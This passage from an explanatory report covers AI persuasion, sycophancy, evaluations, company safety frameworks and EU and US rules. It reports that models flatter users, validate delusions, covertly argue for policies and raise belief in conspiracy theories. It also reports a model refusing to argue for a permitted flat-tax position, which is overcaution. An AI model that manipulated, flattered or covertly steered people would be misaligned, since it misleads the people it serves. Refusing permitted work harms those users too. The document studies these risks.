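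Warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% across two experiments (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave them no clear extra protection.

The figure of one-half is less certain than that interval suggests. When the researchers averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 2.1 points. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, so that would be a reduction of only about a quarter. Both calculations point to a real reduction, but they weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very imprecise.

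DiGiuseppe and Robison had found that a general warning about AI bias made no detectable difference. They warned people that the AI could be biased, while Orchinik and Rand warned them that someone might be using it to persuade them. People may discount a source much more readily when they suspect a motive. This would also explain why disclosing the purpose worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but disclosing the use of AI did not.

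A warning could do harm if it also made people reject accurate answers. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the experiments covered political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not test whether people still believed accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings made people more resistant to arguments that most economists accept.

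If most conversations are honest, it matters a great deal whether a warning weakens all of them or only the misleading ones. In the earlier example, with nine honest conversations for every misleading one, the average shift was 9.6 points towards the truth. A warning that halved the effect of every conversation would reduce the average to 4.8 points. A warning that halved only the effect of the misleading ones would raise it to 10.2. A test of the warning therefore needs to include some people who talk to an accurate chatbot and others who talk to a deceptive one.

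### Training assistants to flatter less

Developers can also try to improve the assistant itself, starting with a written specification of how it should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not be sycophantic or steer users towards their own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also describes influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

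A specification describes how a company wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an OpenAI model argued for political policies when instructed to hide its goal. Tests of finished models are therefore more informative than specifications.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two tests of sycophancy. The first asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, and counts how often the suggestion changes the model's answer. The second takes a real user's question about UFO sightings, adds a belief that aliens are real to one copy and a belief that they aren't to another, and checks whether the replies differ substantially.

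| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after a wrong suggestion | 7% | 4% |
| Gives substantially different replies to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | 35% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |

Grok 4.20 holds to facts better than Grok 4 but adapts to a user's beliefs about as much. The test of adaptation matters more for public opinion because it measures whether people on opposite sides hear different things. Some of those differences may be harmless, since a good reply to a believer might address her reasons. Companies also need to test every release, because a newer version can do worse. The delusion rate in Grok 4.1, which came between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, was 8%, twice the rate in Grok 4.

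To reduce such behaviour, xAI has another AI judge how serious it is and lowers the model's reward accordingly. This is the same kind of penalty as the accuracy check in the earlier calculation, and it depends on the judge recognising flattery. A judge can easily spot the false claim that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner deserved support.

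The same release, Grok 4.20, broke the rules in 32% of test scenarios where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged misuse, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model following such instructions better. Training can thus reduce accidental influence while making a model more useful to someone who wants to influence people on purpose.

xAI's test of manipulation is much weaker. The model has to trick a small, older AI into saying a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of these games and Grok 4 won 13%, and xAI concluded that the new model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. Yet in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Grok 4 raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 points. A model can evidently be bad at the game and good at persuading people.

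Developers can also train a model to resist persuasion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on records of people resisting persuasion, then rewarded the models for keeping their positions. After this training, other AIs shifted the models' stated opinions 62% and 49% less than before. The training might help an assistant keep its position when a user repeatedly presses for agreement, but the researchers tested it only against AI persuaders. A model strongly rewarded for consistency might also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

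Stating the assistant's confidence may help more with errors that many users share. On a set of very hard questions, the typical gap between Grok's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 58 percentage points to 19. If an assistant gives an answer about the effect of a rent cap with only 60% confidence, its users have a reason to look elsewhere, and fewer of them may treat a wrong answer as settled.

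### What company safety frameworks cover

The largest developers also publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI listed persuasion among its tracked risks in December 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion probably fits the last condition worst, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

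OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new Preparedness Framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories. The critic thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

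Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory and recommends against very costly security for such models, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

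Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies the threshold. In a study with 610 people, some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, with a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read arguments on flashcards. The researchers measured opinions and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably more effective, and its results were not close to the level that would trigger an alert.

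Measuring effects on people is a far better test than a word game. But *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports, from Google DeepMind's larger set of studies, that a model's success at influencing people on one subject does not predict its success on another. A model that can't change people's investments might still change their votes, so a company has to test its model on each subject it is worried about.

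OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists influence operations and election interference among its risks but sets no levels for them, although it does for cyberattacks and weapons. It describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand. In August the company was preparing another version of its main framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

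OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, whose success depends heavily on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests leave out. Monitoring is less useful against a slant the company itself introduced, because its investigators look for misuse by customers. Google's framework also treats manipulation as misuse. Neither approach suits an assistant that flatters people or repeats a common mistake when nobody is misusing it.

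### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than company promises because it bans some manipulative AI. It has applied since February 2025 to anyone who sells, supplies or uses such a system in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition in this table. The political bot in the table gives friendly advice while secretly working for a campaign.

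| Condition | Covert political bot | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, because it hides its purpose | Doubtful, because nobody may have chosen flattery as a technique |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because users don't know they should discount its advice | Possible, especially after long conversations |
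| It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible, but hard to prove when votes are secret | Possible, and chat logs may provide evidence |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful if all it does is change a vote | Yes in the worst cases, such as a user who stops taking essential medicine |

The ban is hard to apply to either system, because each has difficulty with a different condition in the table. The political bot uses the kind of technique the ban describes, but the Act's explanatory text emphasises harm to health and finances, and voting for a different party is neither. The case against the bot would be stronger if it gave people the wrong polling date and they lost their vote. The flattering assistant can cause the kind of harm the ban covers, but a regulator would struggle to show that its technique was purposeful. It would be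 easier to accuse a company that knows its training rewards flattery and doesn't change it.

Article 5's ban also applies only if the system leads someone to make a decision. If a chatbot makes a million people more suspicious of vaccines but none of them has yet refused one, its operator could argue that the ban doesn't apply, although a regulator might answer that harm is reasonably likely. An assistant that makes the same unintended error as its rivals is almost certainly outside the ban.

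A separate clause prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. It also applies only when a system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative or deceptive technique. The clause may therefore work better against a companion chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking.

National authorities enforce the ban, and its effect will depend largely on how they and the courts interpret "purposefully" and "significant harm". Regulators can also use older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for privacy violations, including a lack of effective age checks.

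The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to addressing the concern about whole populations. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce, and its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. That is why OpenAI has to discuss, in its newer document, a risk it had dropped from its own framework. But the code leaves developers much freedom in how they measure the risk, and it covers only strategic distortion, which probably excludes flattery that emerges from training.

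### American rules on companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated chatbots that act as friends or partners. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires similar precautions against suicide and lets people sue if a violation injures them. When a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours.

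These laws could prevent some of the worst outcomes of long conversations. But they don't require a chatbot to stop agreeing with its users, and the reminder may do little for people who already know they are talking to a machine. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable advice affected people just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

Since 2019, an older Californian law has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is a bot. An operator can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence suggests that a campaign could do this and lose almost none of its persuasive effect.

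### Open models, free speech and disputed facts

Many of these rules assume that a company controls its model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let others remove its safeguards. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its usage in late 2025. Article 5 covers people who use a modified model as well as the company that made it, but a regulator first has to find those users. Warnings to the public, by contrast, can work whichever model the persuader uses.

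Limits on persuasion can also restrict legitimate speech. Health campaigns, charities and political parties try to change minds, and Bengio and colleagues note that rules against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. Even disclosure has a drawback, since people who learned the chatbot's purpose judged the campaign behind it more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a state can ban. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it probably violated free speech rights.

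A company's restrictions on its own model can unintentionally favour one side. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused in five of ten attempts to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", offering to compare tax systems instead. When they softened the wording slightly, it argued for the flat tax all ten times. The flat tax was the only one of the 60 policies to cause this problem. If a model argues for most policies but refuses to argue for a few, supporters of those few get less help, and voters hear less from them. A restriction that applied to every political position would be fairer, but it would also stop small campaigns from using the tool.

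Training a model to be accurate requires someone to decide what is true. That is easy when the question is which elements sodium bicarbonate contains, but in March 2020 it would have meant training assistants to deny that COVID-19 was airborne. Bengio and colleagues add that training for truthfulness can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. An AI that follows an instruction to be accurate can still mislead people by choosing which facts to present, as happened in the conspiracy experiments.

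Disclosing a chatbot's purpose avoids much of this difficulty, because an auditor can check who paid for the chatbot and what instructions it received without deciding whether rent caps work. But disclosure doesn't reveal a mistake that all the main assistants make in good faith. To find it, someone has to compare the assistants' answers with evidence that did not come from an assistant.
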